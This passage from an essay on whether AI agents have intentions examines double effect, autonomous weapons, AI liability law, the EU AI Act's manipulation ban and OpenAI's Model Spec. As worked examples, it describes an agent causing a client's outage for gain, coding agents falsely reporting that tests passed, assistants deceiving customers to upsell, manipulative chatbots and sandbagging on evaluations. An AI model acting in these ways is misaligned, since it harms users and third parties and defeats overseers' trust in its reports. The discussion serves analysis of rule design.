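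B directly intends the outage. A obliquely intends it if A is almost certain that moving the capacity will cause it. English courts sometimes accept oblique intent as sufficient for murder, so the legal word "intent" can cover harms that count as side effects under the doctrine of double effect. A company that used the legal term in its agents' instructions might therefore inadvertently forbid A's move.

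Ashton's definition also counts a result as an implicit aim if the agent could have chosen an action that was less likely to cause it. A could have left the capacity alone, so on a literal reading, A directly intends the outage too. Ashton defends the clause as a reflection of what courts do when they can't observe what the accused was thinking. But the plane bomber could have stayed at home, so the clause would also make the deaths directly intended, although Ashton classifies them as obliquely intended. The clause may help catch agents that hide their aims, but it can't distinguish A from B.

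### From definitions to language models

Nobody can look up how much a real language model values faster pages, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed. They prove that the two versions are equivalent for an agent that always does what is best by its own preferences, however its environment changes, and that departs from its default only for a definite gain. Researchers can approximate the test by re-running a model from a point in a recorded transcript with one fact changed.

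The behavioural test works well in simple settings. In the video game CoinRun, a player runs through a level to reach a coin, which is normally at the far right. One team trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been aiming for the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was.

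Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but not when the user mentioned an apple. In another conversation, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harm. An evaluator who told B that the second service was about to go down anyway could face the same problem, because B might infer that something else was wrong and leave the capacity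 alone for that reason.

Later work has extended the definitions without settling on one. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a score, the intention quotient. Roughly, it compares how likely the agent made an outcome with the highest and lowest likelihoods it could have given that outcome. This helps with agents that pursue something half-heartedly or imperfectly. But in the capacity case, A and B both make the outage as likely as they can, so both get the top score, and only their behaviour in other situations could distinguish them.

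*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* uses Duff's account of acting with an intention, on which the agent wants a result, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning. A model-free agent learns from rewards which actions to take, without learning to predict their effects, but it could still qualify because training has made it favour the actions that led to the result. The paper admits that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. It probably does, at least for an agent that can't represent the result at all.

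Language models can describe outages in detail, but it can still be doubted whether they have beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. One such theory holds that to believe or desire something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role. According to *AI Wellbeing*, language agents meet this condition because they think in English sentences. *AI Wellbeing* allows that psychofunctionalists might disagree, since they define mental states by their roles in a scientific theory of the human mind, and language agents are built very differently from human minds.

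*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more cautious about goals. We can safely guess that animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, but it is unclear what drives a language model has, if it has any. A chat model that contradicts itself is also hard to interpret, because it only talks. Agents that issue commands are easier to interpret, so in that respect A and B are better candidates for intentions than a chatbot.

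*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that models seem to have no stable beliefs, because they give inconsistent answers to different users and prompts. In reply it appeals to Daniel Dennett's idea that something is an intentional agent if treating it as one is a good way to explain and predict what it does. It argues that if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, or even indispensable, that is good evidence that they are agents. Two other papers are sceptical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It grants that a model's words might be about things in the world, but denies that this would show that the model means anything by them. According to *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a mental state is about something only for a subject, and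 a morally responsible agent must be able to endorse, revise and answer for what it does.

How much of this matters depends on why one is asking. To predict whether B will look for another way to cause the outage, an overseer needs to know only that B reliably acts in ways that produce outages and stops when it has one. Dennett's standard and the behavioural test are each enough for that. Quinn's objection to presuming that people are available for one's purposes requires more, since it is doubtful that an agent presumes anything about the second client merely because it assigns 50 to the client's customers. So B could have an intention by these definitions and still lack whatever makes a human's bad intention wrong.

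### Whether a system without duties can act impermissibly

The philosopher Linda Eggert raises a more basic problem about autonomous weapons, which choose whom to attack without a human decision, and self-driving cars. These systems can't judge whether causing a harm is right or wrong, so they don't seem to have duties. On the usual view, violating someone's right means breaching a duty owed to that person. If machines have no duties, and a self-driving car kills a pedestrian through no human's fault, it is unclear how her rights could have been violated.

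Eggert rejects treating the victim's death as bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because this takes too little notice of the victim's rights, which normally give rise to claims to compensation. She finds some appeal in a view Thomson once defended, that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. But she suspects McMahan was right to reply that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't be subject to a moral constraint. She also considers designing machines to behave as if they had duties, but thinks that complying with a duty involves knowing that one is doing what morality requires.

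Thomson's view at least fits well with her claim that neither an agent's intentions nor its beliefs affect permissibility. If all that matters is what an act does to people and what rights they have, it is less strange to apply the word "impermissible" to a machine. But we can make sense of the capacity case without applying the word to a machine. The second client has a contract with the hosting company, and the company plainly has duties. When we ask whether A may move the capacity, we can be asking whether the company may let A do so.

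Eggert would say that this leaves open which principles the machine should follow. They could differ from the principles for people. For example, a driver may give some priority to her own life, but a government might have to insist that self-driving cars treat everyone's life equally. Eggert also argues that autonomous weapons need stricter principles than soldiers, because we can excuse soldiers for harming innocent people under pressure, and machines have no such excuse. This argument is weaker than the driving example, because a soldier with an excuse has still acted impermissibly, so the difference seems to concern blame and not what either may do.

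She describes a further puzzle about harming people as a means. Suppose it is wrong to push the large man in front of the trolley partly because of the pusher's attitude to him. That reason wouldn't apply to a robot without attitudes, so it might be permissible for the robot to push him, and perhaps for us to put the robot there. Similarly, if Quinn's objection to using people doesn't apply to B, a company could avoid it by having software use them instead.

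Eggert suggests relying on reasons that come from the potential victims, with rules such as never killing civilians. Scanlon's account already does this. If nobody may justify a death by citing what others would gain from it, the people who station the robot on the bridge can't justify its push by citing the five lives it saves. The puzzle is mainly a problem for those who think harming someone as a means is wrong because of the agent's state of mind. Even they can look at the state of mind of whoever put the robot there, though that won't help if nobody foresaw what it would do.

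### Autonomous weapons and acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned the absence of a state of mind into an objection to autonomous weapons in 2015. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarizes it, they argued that deploying these weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as human beings do. In outline, the argument is:

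1. Someone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon can't act for reasons, because it has no beliefs or desires and can't regard anything as a reason.
3. So there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide whom to kill, however good its decisions are.

To support the first step, they imagined a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who kills only legitimate targets. They also imagined a sociopath who follows the rules of war but is unmoved by the deaths he causes. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man if an ordinary soldier were available, and an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. They thought this objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

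The second step is less secure than it looked in 2015, given the arguments that language agents can have beliefs and desires. But the dispute about intention concerns the first step. The paper explicitly defends the view that a person must have the right intention to act rightly, which Thomson and Scanlon deny, though it cites Scanlon's account of what it is to take something as a reason. On Thomson and Scanlon's view, if a weapon kills only people whom a soldier would be permitted to kill, the fact that it doesn't act for reasons doesn't make the killing impermissible.

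The argument also doesn't follow from McMahan's view, on which wrongful aims are objectionable but agents needn't act for the best reasons. An agent with no reasons has no wrongful aim. So the objection needs a principle stronger than double effect, one on which the mere absence of a good reason counts against a killing. The racist soldier doesn't support that principle, because he has a wrongful aim. The sociopath is the relevant example, and our unease about him may come from doubting that someone so indifferent would keep to the rules. If we could be sure that he would, it would be much less clear that sending him is wrong.

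Whether the weapon acts wrongly is also a separate question from whether a commander may deploy it. If McMahan's commander may send the pilot with the bad intention, a commander could permissibly use an autonomous weapon even if it acted wrongly in some sense.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* responds to the objection by arguing that autonomous weapons might be preferable to ordinary troops. If the weapons can't act for the right reasons, they can't act for the wrong ones either, whereas real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge. The paper also considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it, and denies that this would favour human troops. Simpson also thinks the original argument is unsound.

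The objection also has a strange consequence. It doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, which doesn't choose whom to kill, but it would apply to a mine that could recognize civilians and spare them, because that mine would be choosing without the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accepted this and said that the lives saved could outweigh the objection. Even so, it is odd that there is any objection to the better mine that doesn't apply to the worse one.

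Purves and Jenkins have since explored a different explanation with Michael Skerker. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* places the wrong in the person who deploys the weapon, so there is no need to specify what the weapon's reasons would have to be. This is a better place to look for an objection, because the person clearly has duties and can act for reasons.

The right-reasons objection wouldn't help the hosting company much in any case. If AI systems can't act for reasons, the two agents can't differ in that A moves the capacity for a good reason and B for a bad one. The objection would then count equally against both, and against any other software the company allowed to take a client offline.

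## The case for AI rules that do not mention intention

Anyone who doubts that AI systems have intentions, or that an overseer could discover them, may prefer rules that don't mention intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024) recommend such rules for the law in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. In free speech, copyright and criminal law, liability often depends on what the person who caused the harm intended. Current AI programs, in their view, don't have intentions as humans do. So a company that gave an employee's work to a program might escape liability for something the employee would have been liable for, because nobody had the necessary intention.

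This is an argument about which laws to have, so people on either side of the dispute about permissibility can accept it.

### Ascribed intentions and objective standards

Ayres and Balkin describe two methods that courts already use to judge corporations, which have no minds, and people whose thoughts are hard to discover. Sometimes courts ascribe an intention. In American tort law, if someone knows a result is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway, courts treat him as if he had wanted it. In other cases they apply an objective standard, which measures conduct against what a reasonable person would do. A careless driver who causes a crash is liable for negligence even if he was doing his best.

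Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. They would also require the people who design, maintain and use a program to take reasonable care, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. Where the law is already stricter, as it is for trustees and other fiduciaries, they think it should be just as strict when a program does the work, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by replacing a person with software.

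People and companies, never the program itself, are responsible for what a program does on their behalf. They are also responsible for training or supervising it badly, and for offering it to others when it foreseeably causes harm.

Both methods treat agents A and B alike in the capacity case. Each agent could foresee the outage, so a court would ascribe to both the intention to cause it. Under an objective standard, the court would instead examine whether the hosting company had taken reasonable care to prevent unjustified outages.

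The objective standard seems the better of the two methods. The tort rule covers results that someone knows are substantially certain, but Ayres and Balkin's much wider presumption covers anything foreseeable. If a model invents a fact in one answer out of a hundred, it will foreseeably mislead somebody, but any particular answer is probably correct. Saying that the model intends each error is a strained fiction. An objective standard lets a court hold the developer liable for careless design without that fiction.

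Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, call the premise that AI has no intentions "metaphysical denial", because courts have never needed direct access to a mind to find intent. But Ayres and Balkin could give up the premise and keep most of their proposal. Even if AI systems have intentions, those intentions may be hard to establish, and courts adopted objective standards for people partly because of the same difficulty.

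### Why human speakers get a more lenient test

Some American laws do make liability depend on what a person actually knew or meant. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in cases about online threats must show that the defendant had some understanding that his messages were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people may otherwise keep quiet about things they are entitled to say, because they are unsure what the law allows, fear that a court will make a mistake, or want to avoid the expense of a case. The Court accepted that this requirement would leave some harmful speech unpunished.

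Ayres and Balkin think this reasoning doesn't apply to AI. A program has no political liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't make it censor itself. Without those reasons for a lenient test, only the harm to the people defamed or threatened is left to consider.

One objection is that people want to read what the programs write, and American law protects listeners as well as speakers. Ayres and Balkin reply that the standard is generally the same whether the law is protecting speakers or listeners. For example, courts don't excuse a speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice just because the audience wanted to hear it.

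This reply is weak. The example shows that listeners' interests don't protect speech *beyond* the actual malice rule, but the objection is that those interests might justify keeping the rule. If the standard is the same for speakers and listeners, that seems to favour the objection. Liability can also deter developers, even if it can't deter their programs. A company that is liable for careless falsehoods about politicians might train its model not to discuss any allegations against them, even true ones. Ayres and Balkin are right that this wouldn't harm the model, but it might do a lot of harm to its users.

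The objection applies mainly to speech. When a hosting agent moves capacity from one client to another, nobody's freedom of expression is at stake, so the case for a lenient test is weaker.

### The invented list of crimes

In Ayres and Balkin's main example, a user asks a language model to list a certain person's crimes, and the model replies with crimes that never happened, with dates. In a similar case in 2023, Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had wrongly described him as accused of embezzling from a foundation.

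If the person in the example is a public figure, he would have to prove actual malice, and Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in a language model. They don't want courts to treat the model as a careless journalist either, because it doesn't research a topic as a journalist should. They compare it to a badly designed product. Its designers should be liable if they were negligent, which means that they have to:

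- choose training material with reasonable care
- build in filters for potentially harmful output
- test the model thoroughly and update it when new problems appear
- warn users when the model is especially likely to defame someone.

A warning doesn't excuse a bad design. Designers have to plan for foreseeable misuse, since some people will certainly try to use a model to defame others. If one company pretrains the model, another fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, what each owes the victim depends on its part in the process.

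Ayres and Balkin leave out only the intentions of AI systems, so users' intentions still count. If someone sets out to get a model to defame a public figure and doesn't care whether the result is true, Ayres and Balkin would treat that as actual malice. A user without that purpose must still take reasonable steps to check what the model wrote before publishing it.

### Rewriting "do not aim at harm"

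A duty of reasonable care doesn't settle which harms it is reasonable to cause. Courts often judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and Ayres and Balkin recommend this test for badly designed AI. But a court that counted every extra order as useful would include the orders from customers stranded by the outage. Scanlon's account of when principles allow exceptions suggests leaving those orders out, because the good that comes from harming someone doesn't normally justify harming him. Instead of telling its agents not to aim at harm, the hosting company could tell them:

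> Do not act where the only justification for the harm is the benefit the harm itself brings.

Read literally, this rule would permit moving the capacity if doing so also made the shop's pages very slightly faster, because the stranded customers' orders would no longer be the *only* justification. The agent should therefore ignore any benefit that comes from the harm, and act only if the other benefits justify the action.

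Suppose the company puts the total cost of moving the capacity at 40, including the harm to the second client, and the value of the stranded customers' orders at 50. As before, A acts to speed up the pages and B acts to deal with the outage. The table shows what A and B may do under each rule when faster pages are worth 60, 20 or nothing.

| Value of faster pages | Agent | "Do not aim at the outage" | Rewritten rule |
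|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | May move | May move |
| 60 | B | May not | May move |
| 20 | A, underrating the harm | May move | May not |
| 20 | B | May not | May not |
| 0 | A, wrongly expecting a speed-up | May move | May not |
| 0 | B | May not | May not |

At 60, the faster pages alone justify the move, so the rewritten rule allows B to make it even though B's aim is to cause the outage. The second client is no worse off than if A had made the move.

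At 20, the move is worthwhile only if the stranded customers' orders count. A would normally stay put, but it might move if it gave too little weight to the second client's losses. A rule against aiming at the outage wouldn't stop it, because A would still be acting for the speed-up. The company could also require the agent to have a proportionate reason, as the doctrine of double effect does. But it would still have to decide whether the stranded customers' orders count towards that reason, which the rewritten rule settles.

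In the last two rows, the shop's pages are already as fast as they can be, so moving the capacity brings in orders only by causing the outage. Both rules forbid B to do this. A has no reason to move the capacity unless it wrongly expects a speed-up. The rewritten rule forbids the move on the actual facts, but agents can act only on forecasts. If A's forecast was reasonable, the company might sensibly apply the rule to the forecast, and then both rules would permit A to go ahead.

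The rewritten rule differs from the original in two main ways. It allows a badly motivated agent to do something that has an adequate justification, and it forbids a careless agent to do something that lacks one. The second difference is a clear advantage. Whether the first is an advantage depends partly on whether one agrees with Scanlon about the terror bomber who also destroys a military facility. McMahan could adopt the rewritten rule for practical reasons and still believe that B acts impermissibly at 60.

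Agents can apply the rewritten rule without what Thomson called "looking inward". They have to estimate how many orders the shop would gain if the second service somehow stayed up, and the company can check that estimate against its records. But the company shouldn't rely on B for the estimate, since an agent that values the outage might exaggerate the speed-up.

Both rules also need exceptions. Suppose criminals take over a client's service and use it to attack other websites. An agent that disconnects the service aims at an outage, and the benefit comes from the outage, so both rules would forbid it. Scanlon makes an exception for self-defence, and a hosting company would need a similar one.

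### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The European Union already has a rule that covers harmful results whether or not anyone intended them. Article 5 of its AI Act bans systems that use subliminal techniques, deception or purposeful manipulation with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments legislators made in July 2026, shows that this wording is still current. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

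The European Commission originally proposed to ban only systems meant to change people's behaviour. The European Parliament had the words "or the effect" added to widen the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. *Recital 29* in the Act's explanatory preamble, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the companies that provide or use a system need not have intended significant harm for the ban to apply.

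The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* are not binding, but they give the fullest account of how the ban works. One example is a well-being chatbot that its provider designed to encourage healthy habits. Even though the provider wanted users to be healthy, the ban applies if the chatbot exploits their vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and someone could reasonably expect heart attacks to follow, unless the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

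Even the word "objective" needn't refer to what a person wanted. According to the Commission, the objective can belong to the provider, to the company using the system, or to the system itself "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". For example, a system might learn to manipulate people because its training data contained many examples of manipulation, or because human reviewers gave it better ratings when it did. The Commission doesn't explain what makes it true that a system has such an objective. It has less need to explain this than the hosting company would under a rule against aiming at outages, because a distorting effect is enough even without an objective.

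But the ban still depends partly on purpose, because it covers manipulative techniques only if they are "purposefully" manipulative. The Commission takes this to mean techniques that someone designed to undermine people's free choices, or that "objectively aim" to do so. If the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions, the technique doesn't count as purposefully manipulative. A regulator may therefore still have to decide whether a chatbot has learned to manipulate people or has misled a few of them by accident.

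A newer ban requires intention from users of AI systems but not from providers. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. People and organizations that use a system break the ban only if they use it for that purpose, so generating an image accidentally doesn't violate it.

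This is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend for defamation, which is to hold designers to an objective standard and to consider what users were trying to do. This division seems sensible because a user's prompts are often good evidence of his purpose, and a provider can do much more than a user to make a system safe.

### Honest errors, over-caution and foreseeability

A rule that depends only on results can treat an honest error like a deception. Suppose two shopping assistants wrongly tell customers that a cheap kettle is out of stock. One has misread the stock records, and the other has learned in training that saying this gets customers to buy a more expensive kettle. The customers hear the same falsehood and lose the same amount of money, but most people would see a difference between the two cases.

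The Commission tries to allow for this. In its view, a chatbot that only makes things up by mistake may not be using a deceptive technique, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The system must also not be meant for, or used in, sensitive areas such as health or elections. These conditions depend on what the provider did and where people use the system, so a regulator can check them without a theory of what the chatbot was trying to do. Ayres and Balkin could similarly say that a developer is liable for either kettle assistant if, and only if, the developer failed to take reasonable care.

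That is a fair answer about liability, but the developer still has to know which fault to fix, because better stock records won't help with an assistant that has learned to mislead people. An objective rule gives the developer a reason to find out, although the rule doesn't depend on the answer.

Objective rules may also make companies too cautious. The fine for breaking the ban on manipulation can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider might remove useful features that carry only a small risk. The Commission says regulators should interpret the ban narrowly, partly for this reason. Lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and a music service may use AI to detect listeners' moods and suggest songs to match, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

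In discussing copyright, Ayres and Balkin also suggest protecting companies that follow a list of precautions. A developer might have to filter out answers that copy long passages, block prompts that contain unlicensed works, and remove material when the owner asks. Its use of copyrighted works would then count as fair use, even if some copying still occurred. They compare this to a 2023 American bill that would have made companies strictly liable for certain financial offences involving AI unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

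Such lists should work well where the precautions are easy to specify. The hosting company could require its agents to check the second client's contract, estimate the length of the outage and apply the rewritten rule. Over-caution is a greater danger with speech, because it is harder to specify in advance what a careful developer would let a model write about a politician.

Finally, people will disagree about what was foreseeable. Developers may argue that nobody could have foreseen a harm because the system caused it in a new or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about American negligence law, argues that this puts the responsibility in the wrong place. The hosting company might not have predicted that an agent would raise one client's orders by stranding another's customers, but it could certainly have predicted that an agent told to raise orders and given control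 over capacity might cause an outage. If a rule only requires that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, the company is not excused because the harm happened in an unusual way.

This answer has a limit, because almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. Everyone knows that a chatbot could upset someone. If that were enough, a duty of reasonable care would be nearly the same as liability for everything that goes wrong. The Commission excludes factors outside the system that the provider could neither reasonably foresee nor control, such as events in a user's own life that make him depressed. It also says that a system's opacity may affect whether regulators find a causal link between the system and the harm, but not in which direction. If opacity made that finding less likely, providers would have a reason not to study their own systems. Regulators could avoid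 this by requiring providers to test for the kinds of harm that similar systems have already caused, and by treating a failure to test as carelessness.

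## The case for AI rules that do mention intention

Objective rules work best when people can recognize a harm, such as an outage, without knowing why anyone caused it. But developers also want to prevent some conduct that is hard to describe without mentioning an aim. For example, a model that says something false by accident hasn't lied. Similarly, a model that fails a test is secretly holding back only if it is trying to do worse than it could, not if the questions are too hard for it.

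### Deceiving, manipulating and holding back

Like the two shopping assistants, two coding agents might make the same false report for different reasons. Both say that a program passed all its tests, when it failed three. One agent misread the log, while the other read it correctly but wants the user to accept the work.

A flat ban on false reports would cover both agents, but no agent can avoid every error. The second agent could also evade the ban by skipping the three tests and truthfully reporting that the program had passed every test the agent ran. A more careful rule would forbid an agent from saying anything its information shows to be false, or leaving out facts the user would obviously want. This rule refers to what the agent knows but not to its aims, yet it covers nearly everything people call deception.

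The aim seems to matter most when an agent has a good reason to keep quiet. A sales assistant that is not allowed to discuss an unannounced product can expect some customers to conclude that no new product is coming. It seems worse if the assistant keeps quiet so that they will draw this conclusion and buy the existing product. But Scanlon could say that confidentiality justifies the silence either way, and that the aim affects only how we judge the assistant.

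Knowing an agent's aim also helps an overseer predict what the agent will do next. If the user asks to see the log, an agent that misread it will probably find its mistake, whereas a deceptive agent has a reason to alter the log. So for most deception, the rule could refer to what the agent knows, and overseers could treat the agent's aim as evidence of further risk.

Manipulation is harder to define by knowledge alone. A good teacher knows that her explanations will change what her students believe, but she isn't manipulating them. A chatbot that tells a lonely user it is sorry to see him go might be imitating good manners, or it might have learned in training that this remark keeps people talking. The EU ban deals with such cases by requiring significant harm, so it misses influence that does little harm to any one person, such as keeping millions of people online ten minutes longer than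 they wanted. A rule against aiming to keep people online longer than they want would cover this, but so would a rule against remarks that work only because the user is lonely.

Secret underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, makes a better case for mentioning aims. Evaluators might test whether a model can help someone attack a computer network, and the developer would then use the score to decide which safeguards it needs. A rule can't sensibly forbid low scores, but it could require the model to do as well in a test as it would elsewhere, and evaluators could check this by removing the signs of a test. A model might break that rule innocently because an unusual format confuses it. Its score would be as misleading as a deliberately low one, but the evaluators could fix the format. If the model is holding back on purpose, they have to doubt its other results too.

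For the evaluators, then, the model's aim is again evidence of risk. But the model can't simply decide to score well. It can only try to answer correctly, so instructing it to try means instructing it to have an aim.

### Aims and effects in the Model Spec

OpenAI's instructions to its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), include rules about both aims and effects. The table sorts some of these rules, as worded in October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes, including principles for teenage users in December 2025 and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits in August 2026.

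| Rule | What it requires of the model | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No other objectives | Pursue only goals that its instructions entail | Aim |
| Don't have an agenda | Never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own | Aim |
| Do not lie | Avoid intentional falsehoods and deliberate omissions that mislead | Aim and knowledge |
| Control and communicate side effects | Keep its impact small, proportionate and reversible | Effect |
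| Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy | Keep to the agreed tasks, costs and time limits | Conduct |
| Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors | Get things right, or express doubt | Effect |

The Model Spec's main rule about aims, the rule against other objectives, forbids a model to pursue revenue for OpenAI, its own preservation, extra computing power or the enforcement of morality "as ends in themselves". The model may still consider them as a means of carrying out its instructions. The rule is narrower than double effect, which covers harmful means as well as harmful ends. In the capacity case, agent B's end is more orders, which is what the operator asked for, and the outage is only its means. So the rule doesn't forbid what B does.

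The rule about side effects does apply to B, even though B's outage would count as a means under double effect. OpenAI's examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files, which an agent often does on purpose. Programmers use the term this way, for any change a program makes to the world outside it. OpenAI also tells models to prefer approaches that are minimally disruptive to non-users. That preference covers the second client, whether the agent aims at the outage or only expects it.

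One of OpenAI's examples shows what the ban on seeking revenue adds. A user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan. A good answer compares the plans and mentions that the free one may be enough, while a bad answer urges her to upgrade. OpenAI allows the model to recommend a paid plan if it suits the user best. If it does suit her best, but the model recommends it to make money for OpenAI, she still gets the right advice. However, a model with this aim would also recommend the paid plan to people it doesn't suit. Evaluators could test for this by changing which plan is profitable and checking whether the advice changes.

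In its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI describes "No other objectives" as a commitment about the company's own intentions. On that reading, the rule is partly a promise not to train models to sell things to people against their interests. Investigators could use the company's documents to check whether it kept that promise, without having to determine the model's intentions.

Developers can override "Do not lie," which looks like the Model Spec's clearest rule about an aim. In one example, a company wants to hide which model its chatbot runs on, and in the approved reply the bot claims not to know. That reply is as clearly meant to mislead as many forbidden lies, but it is acceptable under the Model Spec because someone with the authority to request it did so.

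The Model Spec also separates "misaligned goals" from "execution errors" when it lists the risks of AI. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia breaks the rule about accuracy whether it is mistaken or lying, but the two categories are kept apart for practical reasons, because each risk has its own remedies. For example, clarifying questions help with a misunderstood task, and expressing uncertainty helps with factual mistakes.

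### Guiding a model when nobody can check

A rule against seeking revenue might change what a model does even if no outsider could tell whether the model was seeking it. People follow rules that others can't check. A juror who hears inadmissible evidence, for example, can try to ignore it, although nobody will know whether she succeeded. Rules about aims can also take effect earlier than rules about results. An agent that follows a rule against aiming to cause outages won't search for ways to cause one, so it may never come up with the command that a rule about results would have to forbid.

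Thomson objects that an agent deciding whether it may act should consider the facts rather than examine its own aims. The rule against other objectives partly avoids this objection. Suppose an agent repairing a web page could collect the passwords to several other systems. It can check whether the repair requires them and leave them alone if it doesn't, without having to work out what it secretly wants.

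This is a good answer, but it makes the mention of aims less important. A rule against collecting passwords that the task doesn't require would give the agent the same guidance. If the task does require them, the agent should collect them even if it would also like to use them for something else. Its other aims then matter because of what it may do with the passwords later. So intention affects the agent's choice mainly by directing its search for plans. Thomson seems right that once the agent has a plan, it needs only the facts to assess it.

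The comparison with the juror has another weakness, because she presumably cared about fairness before the judge told her to ignore the evidence. A model's tendency to follow a rule comes largely from training, where people or other models grade its actions. If graders can't tell the coding agent that misread the log from the one that lied, they can't penalize only the lie. If they reward false reports of success that they fail to catch, they may even teach the model to lie. Honesty learned in cases that graders can check might carry over to those they can't, but a developer would want evidence that it had. If nobody can ever check whether a rule was followed, the rule is therefore less useful for a model than for a juror.

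### Following laws that mention mental states

Many existing laws refer to what a person knew or intended. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should have legal duties about as broad as those of human beings, including core parts of criminal law. In high-stakes settings such as government, they want the law to require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. They point out that models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. They propose this as a complement to holding developers and users liable, which is a weak safeguard in government because officials are often immune from lawsuits.

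It isn't currently clear what an AI agent would have to do to follow the law. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling AI agents to follow the law to telling cows or rocks to do so, since legal duties apply to persons and AI agents aren't persons. A company could instead tell its agents to do nothing that would be illegal for a human. But whether an act is illegal for a human often depends on the human's state of mind, so the agent would need some equivalent. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss AI mental states together with the objection that their proposal treats software too much like people.

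The difficulty is smaller than it sounds for laws that depend on knowledge. Fraud, roughly, requires making a statement you know is false to get someone to rely on it. An agent can check the stock records before telling a customer that her parcel has left the warehouse, and it shouldn't send the message if they show the parcel is still there. It can do this without settling whether it has beliefs in the philosophical sense. If the law ignored knowledge and banned every false statement that customers relied on, the agent would break it whenever the records were wrong, and could be sure of obeying only by telling customers nothing. The knowledge requirement limits the ban to false statements the agent can avoid.

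Burglary depends more directly on an aim. It usually means entering a building unlawfully in order to commit a crime inside, and a burglar is guilty even if he takes nothing. The obvious worry is what he would have done next. An agent that breaks into a client's server to copy its data poses a similar risk, and an overseer who stopped it before it copied anything would have to judge its purpose. Intention matters here mostly as evidence about later harm.

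O'Keefe and colleagues also want developers to give agents a strong motivation to obey the law. This requirement concerns the agent's aims but applies to the developer. The reason for it is again partly predictive, because an agent that obeyed only when it expected violations to be caught would be dangerous wherever enforcement is weak. The alternative is to hold the agents themselves to an objective standard of care. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists the appropriate standard of care among the topics participants discussed.

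### Legal intent as a tool

Gervais and Nay think that courts can apply the concept of intent to AI without any theory of AI minds. In their view, legal intent has always been a tool that courts use to decide which agreements bind people, how much blame someone deserves and when to impose stricter duties, rather than a simple report of what was in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, for example, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it.

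Courts often infer purpose from persistence, so Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents persist. They told an agent to build a working server with a login system, then obstructed it with missing software, permission errors, conflicting ports and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. It completed the task more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the obstacles were mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that severe obstacles forced it to find a new approach, such as using another programming language.

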